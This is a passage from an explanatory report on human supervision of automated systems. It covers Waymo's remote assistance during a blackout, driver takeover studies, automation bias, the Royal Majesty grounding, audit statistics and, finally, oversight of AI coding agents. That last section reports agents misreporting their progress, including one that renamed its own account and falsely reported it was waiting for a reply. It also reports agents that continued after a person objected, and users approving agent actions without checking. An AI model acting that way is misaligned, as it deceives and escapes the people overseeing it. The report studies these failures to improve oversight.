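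KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but 70 is Waymo's figure for the number on duty at once, so the total must be higher. The 70 also include a team that handles crashes and emergencies. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* reports that the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 cars by September 2026, so the February ratio may be out of date.

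Whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes. If each request took two minutes, the agents could handle at most 2,100 an hour, or one from each car every 86 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, investigated seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and found that none would disclose how often its remote staff intervened.

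On 20 December, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car may occasionally ask an agent to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

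A Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the cars had coped fairly well early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reports. By the evening, the cars were meeting more dark junctions and sending more requests than the agents could handle. In a queue, extra demand makes little difference at first, but waits grow very quickly as the people serving it approach their limit.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead refers to nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so far fewer cars may have been involved. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires,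 including the one at the substation.

The power cut also led to a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they were once on hold for 53 minutes. The outage had left cars needing help, but it also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which may have made it harder for some of the cars to get that help.

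In a post for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing the street might require moving particular cars first. Agents who handle each car's request separately, in the order it arrives, could spend time on a car that is still blocked.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The cars followed their programming, but that programming was also part of the problem. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was much smaller. It is sensible for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark junction, but it can be harmful when hundreds of cars ask at once.

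The benefits office's escalation rule, which sends a case to a person if p × r × L > k, helps explain this. The burden of a review, k, includes the delay it causes to every other case in the queue. On a normal day this delay is close to zero. During the blackout, each confirmation held up all the cars behind it, so a car should have requested confirmation only if its uncertainty was much higher than usual. A fixed threshold for requests can't adjust for this delay.

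Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the city that it had introduced a system to triage problems. Fewer requests will shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks in an unusual situation. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often an agent's answer changed what a car was about to do, which Waymo did not report.

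A quick answer can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies had given assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

The same investigation pays much attention to the delay in the connection between cars and agents, which for Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour. It matters less for an agent answering a request sent by a stationary car, and during the blackout it was trivial compared with the wait for a free agent.

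### Taking over a moving car

A robotaxi that needs help can usually stop, but a person in an ordinary car with automated driving may have to take over while the car is moving. Researchers have therefore measured how long this takes.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond on average, but the averages in different conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a phone or another device. Response times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so a system designed around the average driver would leave many people without enough time.

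A person can take over quickly but poorly. *"Take Over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared drivers who had five seconds before reaching a hazard with drivers who had seven. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

The drivers may not have understood what was around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people videos of motorway traffic that lasted between one and 20 seconds. After each video, the participants placed cars on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

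At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car travels roughly 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 20. A driver might have their hands on the wheel within 80 metres but not know until much later whether the car behind is catching up. That may be soon enough if the right response is to brake, but to change lanes the driver also needs to know about the car behind.

Real takeovers could well be slower than those in these experiments. Most of the experiments used simulators, and the participants usually knew they were in a study of automated driving, so they had reason to expect a takeover. The measured time also usually starts when the car requests a takeover, so it leaves out the time a driver would need to notice a failure that came without a request.

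### Simpler automation as a safeguard

An organisation could help people notice failures by giving them a second, simpler aid. An experiment with 192 people in simulated air traffic control tested this idea. The simpler automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would come close to it, and left the person to resolve the conflicts, while the more advanced automation resolved them itself. Each participant experienced only one failure.

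When the advanced automation failed but the highlighting still worked, people who had both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the advanced automation, and were eight percentage points less likely to miss it. But when the highlighting failed too, people with both were 15 points more likely to miss the failure than people with only the advanced automation. People who had only the highlighting did worst when it failed, with a miss rate 42 points higher. They had apparently come to rely on it to show them where to look.

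These figures allow an estimate of how independent the two kinds of automation need to be. Suppose the highlighting keeps working in a share q of the advanced automation's failures. Adding the highlighting reduces misses only if 8q is greater than 15(1 − q), or q is above about 65%. If both kinds use the same radar data or the same predictions of where aircraft will go, they may fail together too often to meet that threshold. The estimate is rough because it ignores the 23.6 seconds and treats both differences as exact.

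### Training with real failures

The 2010 review discussed earlier concluded that instructions and training do not prevent automation bias. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a different kind of training with 24 participants, who supervised a simulated process using an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some participants were only warned that the aid could be wrong, while others experienced wrong diagnoses during training.

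The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information participants looked at before they accepted a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but many still didn't check everything they needed to. Later in the experiment the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

Experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. During training, the automation worked perfectly for one group, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for another, and missed some faults for the third. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure.

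People who had trained with faults that the automation failed to detect were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from it. They had learned that it could miss a fault, but apparently not that it could misdiagnose one. The types of training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session.

This suggests that trainers should include every important kind of failure they know about, and that one session will not change trust permanently. Operators who seldom see a failure at work will probably need refresher training or planted test cases.

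### Returning to manual control

An organisation can also occasionally hand an automated task back to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments. Participants watched an automated engine display for three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks by hand. In the middle of the second session, some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes.

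No one detected many automation failures in the first 40 minutes. People who then took manual control for ten minutes went on to detect significantly more failures than those who had not, and the benefit continued into the final session. It made no clear difference whether everyone in a group took over or only those who had been monitoring badly.

This remedy takes little effort if the benefit lasts for hours or days, but the experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period. It also tested whether people monitored better, not whether they could still do the task by hand after months without practice.

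In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

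A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day but leaves the map display on will therefore practise the skills that fade least. To practise the skills that fade most, the pilot would have to switch off the map too, which is safer in a simulator. *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), similarly recommends regular simulator sessions on the parts of the job that operators no longer do routinely. The report adds that automation can erode a crew's ability to work together, because its members have less reason to talk. If so, crews need to practise together as well as individually.

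### Training air defence crews

The US Army had to reconsider its training after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its Patriot missile system can track and engage targets automatically while a crew supervises. This worked well against ballistic missiles, which can arrive too quickly for people to make every decision. But Patriot units were involved in two attacks on friendly forces, 18% of their engagements. Hawley and colleagues attribute the attacks to problems with how the system classified what it was tracking.

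*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) examines what the crews had and had not learned. An Army board of inquiry had criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. A drill teaches a crew to carry out a fixed sequence correctly, but not to recognise that the system has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile or to decide how to respond in the time available.

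The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that training include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agree but warn that this is harder than it seems. If trainers simply add the failures from the last war, crews will learn them as a few more known faults. The surprises in Iraq were examples of a much larger class, and the next ones may look different. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, and they may not know how the system would respond to some of the faults they can predict. Hawley and colleagues also estimate that a scenario loses its value after the same trainees have used it about three times, because they recognise it and begin to play it like a game.

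They therefore recommend that crews first master routine operations, then practise with confusing scenarios that require them to solve problems and change their plans. An expert should watch closely and explain afterwards why each decision was good or bad, because crews learn much less from a scenario without this feedback. The Army should also find out where the automation is unreliable and train crews in those situations.

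All of this takes time, and Hawley and colleagues found that American Patriot crews had much less of it than people in similar jobs:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in charge of engagements | 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer in charge of engagements | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months |

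More than half of the 19-week course for American enlisted operators covered maintenance. The longer programmes also included supervised work, so the figures cannot be used to compare hours of teaching. The figures are also not evidence that longer training prevents mistakes, because Hawley and colleagues did not compare how well the crews performed. They say they do not know how long training should be. They also leave open whether operators should first learn on a less automated system, since an automated one may hide the information that beginners need to become experts.

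Their report is mainly an argument from observation and earlier research, and they did not measure the effect of the training they recommend. A small experiment with pilots supports one part of it. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) taught 20 pilots to respond to problems controlling an unfamiliar aircraft. Ten practised with predictable scenarios that varied little, and ten with unpredictable and varied ones. The second group took longer to identify failures during practice, but understood the problem better and performed better in a surprise test that required both groups to apply what they had learned.

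This is better evidence of transfer than the process-control experiments, but the test still required principles that both groups had practised. A crew that has seen many kinds of misclassified aircraft may recognise a new kind but be no better prepared for a fault in the communications network. Neither the Army's report nor this experiment shows how long the advantage lasts.

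## Errors that no signal flags, and how to measure them

An unflagged error is a failure in a case that the reliability signal marked as safe, so a supervisor who responds to every warning in time still does nothing about it. Every practical signal misses some failures, because it is also an automated function that applies a rule to data and can be wrong. These errors are easy to overlook because an organisation that uses a signal to save attention usually asks nobody to check the cases marked as safe.

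### Why signals miss errors

Some errors go unflagged because the alarm's threshold is set high enough to limit false alarms, but others would go unflagged at almost any reasonable threshold.

One cause is that a system can be wrong and confident. If the benefits office's system has learned a wrong rule about students, it may refuse every student's claim with 99% confidence. Officials who review the 200 least confident decisions instead of 100 will still see hardly any of these refusals.

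A function and its monitor can also share a fault. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a pump controller's faults when its own data are sound, but a fifth of the faults come from a bad sensor that feeds both the controller and the monitor. If the monitor misses all of those, it catches 95% of the other four-fifths, or 76% overall. Engineers who test the monitor by breaking only the controller will still measure 95%.

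Conditions can change after developers tune the signal. If a new law makes the office's system make errors on housing claims, a signal tuned on last year's errors may keep flagging claims from self-employed people. Officials will still find plenty of errors in the flagged decisions, so they may have no reason to think anything has changed.

Finally, a failure that nobody has imagined will have no monitor designed to detect it. Such a failure often involves several parts that each work as intended, so checking each part separately would not reveal it.

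### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island while carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

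According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna began to separate about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. For about 33 hours, the autopilot steered by this estimate, which did not allow for the wind and sea pushing the ship west.

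The receiver did indicate the change, by chirping for one second and then displaying "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant. All testified that they had not seen the letters, although they apparently read the ship's coordinates from the same small screen every hour.

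The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check the mark. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver in dead-reckoning mode, so each company had found its own way to handle lost signals.

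Raytheon developed the receiver in the 1980s, before the GPS satellite system was fully operational and when dead reckoning was common. A receiver that filled gaps in satellite coverage with its own estimates was more useful then than it was later, on a ship whose officers treated GPS as their main source of position.

The ship had several other checks that could have revealed the error:

| Check | Why it did not reveal the error |
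|---|---|
| An alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate | Both positions came from the same compass and speed data, so they agreed |
| Hourly positions plotted on a paper chart | The officers took the positions from the GPS receiver |
| A map on the radar screen showing the ship on its route | The map used the GPS position |
| Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land | It worked, but the officers did not deliberately compare it with GPS |
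| A depth alarm | It was at its harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three |
| A buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane | The chief officer saw a different buoy on radar and did not confirm it by eye |

The top three checks all depended on the failed receiver or the data it used for its estimates. The master had required hourly plotting, but an officer who copied the GPS position onto the chart could not detect a GPS error that way. The other three checks were independent, and any of them could have exposed the error if the officers had used it properly. The NTSB thought a correctly set depth alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

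The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, an average of about half a mile an hour. The position alarm had a limit of 200 metres. If it had compared GPS with a truly independent position, the ship would have passed that limit within a quarter of an hour. The limit would have been too narrow for Loran-C, which could differ from GPS by up to a mile near Bermuda, but even a two-mile limit would have triggered an alarm after about four hours at that rate. The NTSB concluded that an automatic comparison of independent receivers, with an alarm, might have prevented the accident.

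When GPS reception had failed on earlier voyages, usually for a few minutes, the ship's position had typically jumped about on the map and set off the position alarm. Neither happened on the final voyage, but the officers had also learned to expect a warning. The NTSB suggests that they had therefore come to rely on the alarm, which should have been a backup, instead of looking for the letters on the receiver. Wiener and Curry had called this kind of swap a "primary/backup inversion" in 1980.

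Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights not normally visible from the shipping lane. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. Because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", he also told the master that he had seen the next buoy in the lane when he hadn't. Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act. Nobody had foreseen this failure, but the NTSB concluded that failure mode and effects analysis would probably have revealed the system's weaknesses.

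### Do people check unflagged cases less carefully?

Targeted supervision is meant to reduce the number of unflagged cases people review. It does more harm if people also become worse at finding errors in those they still review. Research on visual search suggests two reasons this might happen.

Errors are rarer in unflagged cases, and people are bad at finding rare things. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some of these misses could be slips by people used to pressing the "no target" key, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones after researchers removed such slips from the data (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to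 demand stronger evidence before they report one.

The same thing happens to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal work than when six of them later reviewed all 100 cases together. Kunar gives that miss rate in normal work as 30%.

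A good signal makes this problem worse, even if nobody trusts it too much. At the benefits office, 30% of flagged decisions are wrong, but only 2.2% of unflagged ones are, so an official who turns from the flagged decisions to the unflagged ones is looking for much rarer errors.

The other reason is that people may take the absence of a flag as evidence that a case is safe. Kunar tested this with computer-aided detection (CAD), the kind of marking software that Alberdi and colleagues studied. Twenty students with no medical training each viewed 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. Of every 100 images with cancer, 60 had a red box in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a box.

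Students missed the fewest cancers when the box was correct, more when it was misplaced, and the most when there was no box. They only had to report whether there was a cancer, so some may have mistaken the marked spot for it, and the result doesn't show that a misplaced box helped them find the cancer. Measured by d′, they were better at telling images with cancer from images without it when there was no box than when the box was misplaced, but without a box they were the least willing to report a cancer.

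Some of this reluctance was reasonable, because 20 of the 695 images without a box (about 3%) contained a cancer, compared with 26% of the images with a box. But if missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, someone who aims only to minimize the total number of errors may be far too reluctant to report a cancer.

All the students in this experiment used CAD at some point, so the experiment cannot show how many of the unmarked cancers they would have found without it. Earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues included a comparison without CAD. Correct marks helped participants find cancers, but when a cancer had no mark or a misplaced one, participants missed it much more often than when they worked without CAD. These participants were also novices, so the size of the effect may differ in radiologists.

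Drew and colleagues asked people to find a letter T among Ls, and found that wrong or missing marks did less harm when people had to click on an area to get the software's opinion. Kunar tested a version of this idea in which students could choose whether to see the marks, with mixed results. These students used the marks on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers overall, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). The choice made no significant difference to how many unmarked cancers they missed.

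In Kunar's second experiment, students always gave a first answer before seeing the marks and could then change it. They missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms. This is a promising way to review flagged and unflagged cases, but it depends on people doing the first search properly. Du-Crow and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that they searched less of an image the first time when they knew CAD would follow than when they had no CAD.

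Warning people about the software's limits may not be enough either. One experiment varied how accurate CAD was and whether people knew its accuracy. Its conclusion is the paper's title, *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*.

Evidence from actual screening is more encouraging. In the Swedish MASAI trial, no more cancers appeared between screenings when radiologists used AI scores and marks than when they worked without AI. Radiologists using AI may have looked less carefully at low-scoring images, but the system's benefits made up for any harm this caused.

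### What a random audit can show

To find out how many unflagged errors it has, an organisation has to check unflagged cases. The simplest method is a random audit, in which every unflagged case has the same chance of selection. Officials who choose cases that look odd may find more errors, but they will not learn how common errors are in the rest.

A small audit can miss every error. If 20 of the office's 900 unflagged decisions are wrong, an audit of 60 will find none of the errors about one time in four, and a manager may then wrongly conclude that the unflagged decisions are safe.

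There is a simple rule for what a clean audit does show. If a share p of the decisions are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is about (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible error rate, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one audit in 20 would find no errors.

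| Unflagged decisions checked | Highest plausible error rate if the audit finds none | Chance of finding none if 20 of 900 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 60 | 5% | 25% |
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |

If an audit of 60 unflagged decisions finds no errors, the error rate among unflagged decisions could still be 5%, the same as the rate across all 1,000 decisions. The office therefore could not rule out that unflagged decisions are wrong as often as flagged ones, which would make its signal worthless.

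If the audit finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/n. The office can spread 300 checks over 30 days, at ten a day, as long as the system and the claims stay much the same. If they change halfway through, the combined figure will average the old error rate with the new one.

The rule also assumes that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, the bound for a clean audit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. The evidence on rare targets suggests this problem could be serious, because only about one in 45 unflagged decisions contains an error.

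The office can reduce the problem by mixing the 60 audited decisions with the 100 flagged ones and hiding which are which. About 20% of the decisions in the combined pile will then be wrong, and the checker cannot take a missing flag as a sign that a decision is right.

### Combining the two groups

Officials who review flagged decisions and audit unflagged ones have two error rates, and neither applies to the whole system. To combine them, the office weights each rate by its group's share of all decisions:

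overall error rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged + share unflagged × error rate in the audit

Suppose officials review all 100 flagged decisions and find 30 errors, then audit 90 of the 900 unflagged ones and find two. The estimated overall error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2%, or 5%. Dividing the 32 errors by the 190 checks would give 17%, which is too high because the officials checked every flagged decision but only a tenth of the others.

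The audit also provides an estimate of how many errors the signal misses, which reviewing the flagged decisions alone could not provide. Two errors in a tenth of the unflagged decisions suggest about 20 in all of them, so the signal flagged about 30 of 50 errors, or 60%.

One day's estimate is very uncertain. With two errors in 90 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the unflagged error rate runs from about 0.3% to 8%, so the 900 decisions could contain between about three and 70 errors. After ten similar days, the office would have found about 20 errors in 900 checks, and the interval would narrow to between 12 and 31 errors a day. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged decisions, so extra checks are most useful there.

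The audit can select unflagged decisions with different probabilities, as long as the office knows those probabilities. It might check one in three of the 90 decisions that involve the most money and one in 30 of the other 810, for a total of 57 checks. Each error found would then count as 3 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. Two errors in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of 2 × 3 + 1 × 30, or 36 errors. This design covers expensive mistakes well, but a single error found in the second group changes the estimate by 30.

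### Planted test cases

When real failures are very rare, even a large audit may find none. An organisation can instead plant failures and count the ones people catch. This measures how well people detect failures, but not how often real ones occur.

Airports routinely use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and then tells the security officer whether they responded correctly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe three purposes: making targets less rare, giving officers feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measuring each officer's performance. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers who catch too few of the inserted threats, and these officers must pass a test before returning to screening.

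Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats. This shows how well they catch real threats only if the false ones look like real ones. To test this, 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images. They judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The problems were much more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%).

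The 88% figure could therefore be too high. In the worst case, if officers caught all the unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.82 ≈ 0.88). The true overestimate is probably smaller, because the officers who rated the images were told to look for flaws and had plenty of time to do so. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose but that airports should reduce the number of unrealistic images.

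Officers who learn to spot the flaws could inflate their scores. Worse, they might start looking for badly inserted images instead of weapons. Real threats would still be as rare in their experience as before, and the false ones would do little to keep them alert.

The evidence that the method helps officers catch more real threats is mostly indirect. It comes from the experiments with rare targets and from research showing that feedback improves motivation and performance. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to compare how many its officers catch with and without the method. A library of recorded threats also cannot test whether officers would recognise a weapon that nobody has recorded.

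Evans and colleagues added the planted mammograms slowly to keep cancer rare, because they wanted to measure normal performance without changing it. Airports, by contrast, add threats often because they want to change performance. An organisation that plants cases frequently for a month and then stops should not assume that its staff will continue to do as well.

The benefits office could plant invented claims with known errors to test its signal and its officials separately. If the signal flags 30 of 50 planted errors, it catches about 60% of errors of that kind. If officials recognise 80% of the planted errors they see, the office can divide the number of errors found in its audits by 0.8 to estimate how many there really were. But staff can only plant errors they have thought of, so an audit of real decisions is more likely to find a new kind of error.

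### Do random audits waste attention?

Random audits seem to contradict the idea of targeted supervision. If officials at the benefits office move ten of their 100 daily reviews from flagged decisions to random unflagged ones, they correct up to 2.4 fewer errors a day among the flagged decisions and about 0.2 more among the unflagged ones. At £200 per error, the net loss is up to about £440 a day.

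The audit costs much less if the office can pay for extra reviews. Ten more reviews a day cost £40 and save about £36 on average by correcting errors in unflagged decisions, so the net cost is about £4 a day. The objection is therefore strong only when the number of reviews is fixed.

Even then, the comparison omits the audit's purpose, which is to detect changes in the number of unflagged errors. Suppose a change in the law raises that number from 20 a day to 60, which costs another £8,000 a day. The flagged decisions may look the same as before. With ten random checks a day, officials would expect to find six or seven errors in ten working days instead of two. If the office investigated whenever it found five or more errors in ten working days, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change in that time, but it would also investigate needlessly in about 7% of periods when nothing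 had changed.

Over a year of 250 working days, the audit costs up to £110,000 in errors that officials would otherwise have corrected. It pays for itself if it ends one such fault 14 working days sooner than the office would have without it. If claimants appeal quickly against wrong decisions, the office might discover the fault almost as soon anyway. But if nobody complains, for instance because the system overpays people, the fault could continue for years.

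The objection is more convincing when failures are extremely rare and extremely harmful. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 100,000 cases, an organisation would need about 300,000 checks that find no failures. For such failures, it would do better to use an independent check that covers every case, such as an automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C.

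## Selective review of AI agents' actions

Developers of AI agents have also turned to automatic checks, largely because people approve almost everything an agent asks to do. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software for a user.

### What makes agents harder to supervise

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, download the code and start a server. The agent gave the name "Alex Turner" to the account it was using and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

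In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the typical error entered about 18% of the way through and became visible after a further two-thirds of the run. Anyone who checked on the agent during that delay would have seen a reasonable status report. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A reset would not have restored the account's name either.

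Agents' outputs are also open-ended. An attendant can check a price against a list, but new code can be wrong in many ways, and there may be no correct version to compare it with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that an agent produces plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

Some actions take effect before anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, found this problem in 60 of 695 cases, because the agent acted too quickly or did not pause for approval. In 42 cases, a person tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control. In 25 of these, the agent received the person's objection but continued. Because the cases are all failures, these figures do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

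People can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. A person who reviewed only those would look at about one action in 125. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model, Claude, which could not always tell real actions from tests.

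Finally, the person overseeing an AI agent is usually also its user. Officials at the benefits office review decisions because that is their job, but someone who uses a coding agent wants finished code, and every check delays it.

### Ways to divide the checking

Developers have tried several arrangements, and most products combine them:

| Arrangement | What a person checks | What passes unseen | Main cost |
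|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each command or edit before it runs | Harm that emerges only from several steps together | Constant interruptions |
| Exemption rules | Actions that no rule exempts | Harmful uses of an exempted command | Writing rules and keeping them narrow |
| Automated screening | The few cases that the screen escalates | Harmful actions that the screen allows | Computing, and some harmless actions blocked |
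| Questions from the agent | Whatever the agent raises | Mistakes the agent makes without any sign of doubt | Work stops until someone answers |
| Checkpoints and later review | A plan, a batch of changes or the finished work | Steps in between, and effects outside the work under review | Working out what the agent did, perhaps after the harm |

### Approving every action

When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before every file change and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). If a task took 200 such actions and the user needed 15 seconds to review each one properly, the user would spend 50 minutes reviewing, which could easily be longer than the agent spends working.

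Users therefore have a strong incentive to click "approve" without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic considers this a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. This suggests that people think harder about plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is less likely with a single command.

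In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was not subtle. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result does fit earlier evidence that people often miss rare targets.

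In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

### Rules that exempt low-risk actions

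A simple way to reduce approval requests is to exempt actions that can do little harm. Claude Code, for example, can read and search files without asking. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project, with network access off by default, and a separate policy determines when the agent must ask for permission.

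These rules target supervision by function. They depend on how much damage an action could do, not how likely it is to be wrong, so an agent can still write faulty code inside the sandbox without triggering a request.

Users can add their own exemptions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. An exemption can cover far more than the user intended. Someone tired of approving small Python scripts might exempt every command that begins with "python", but a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

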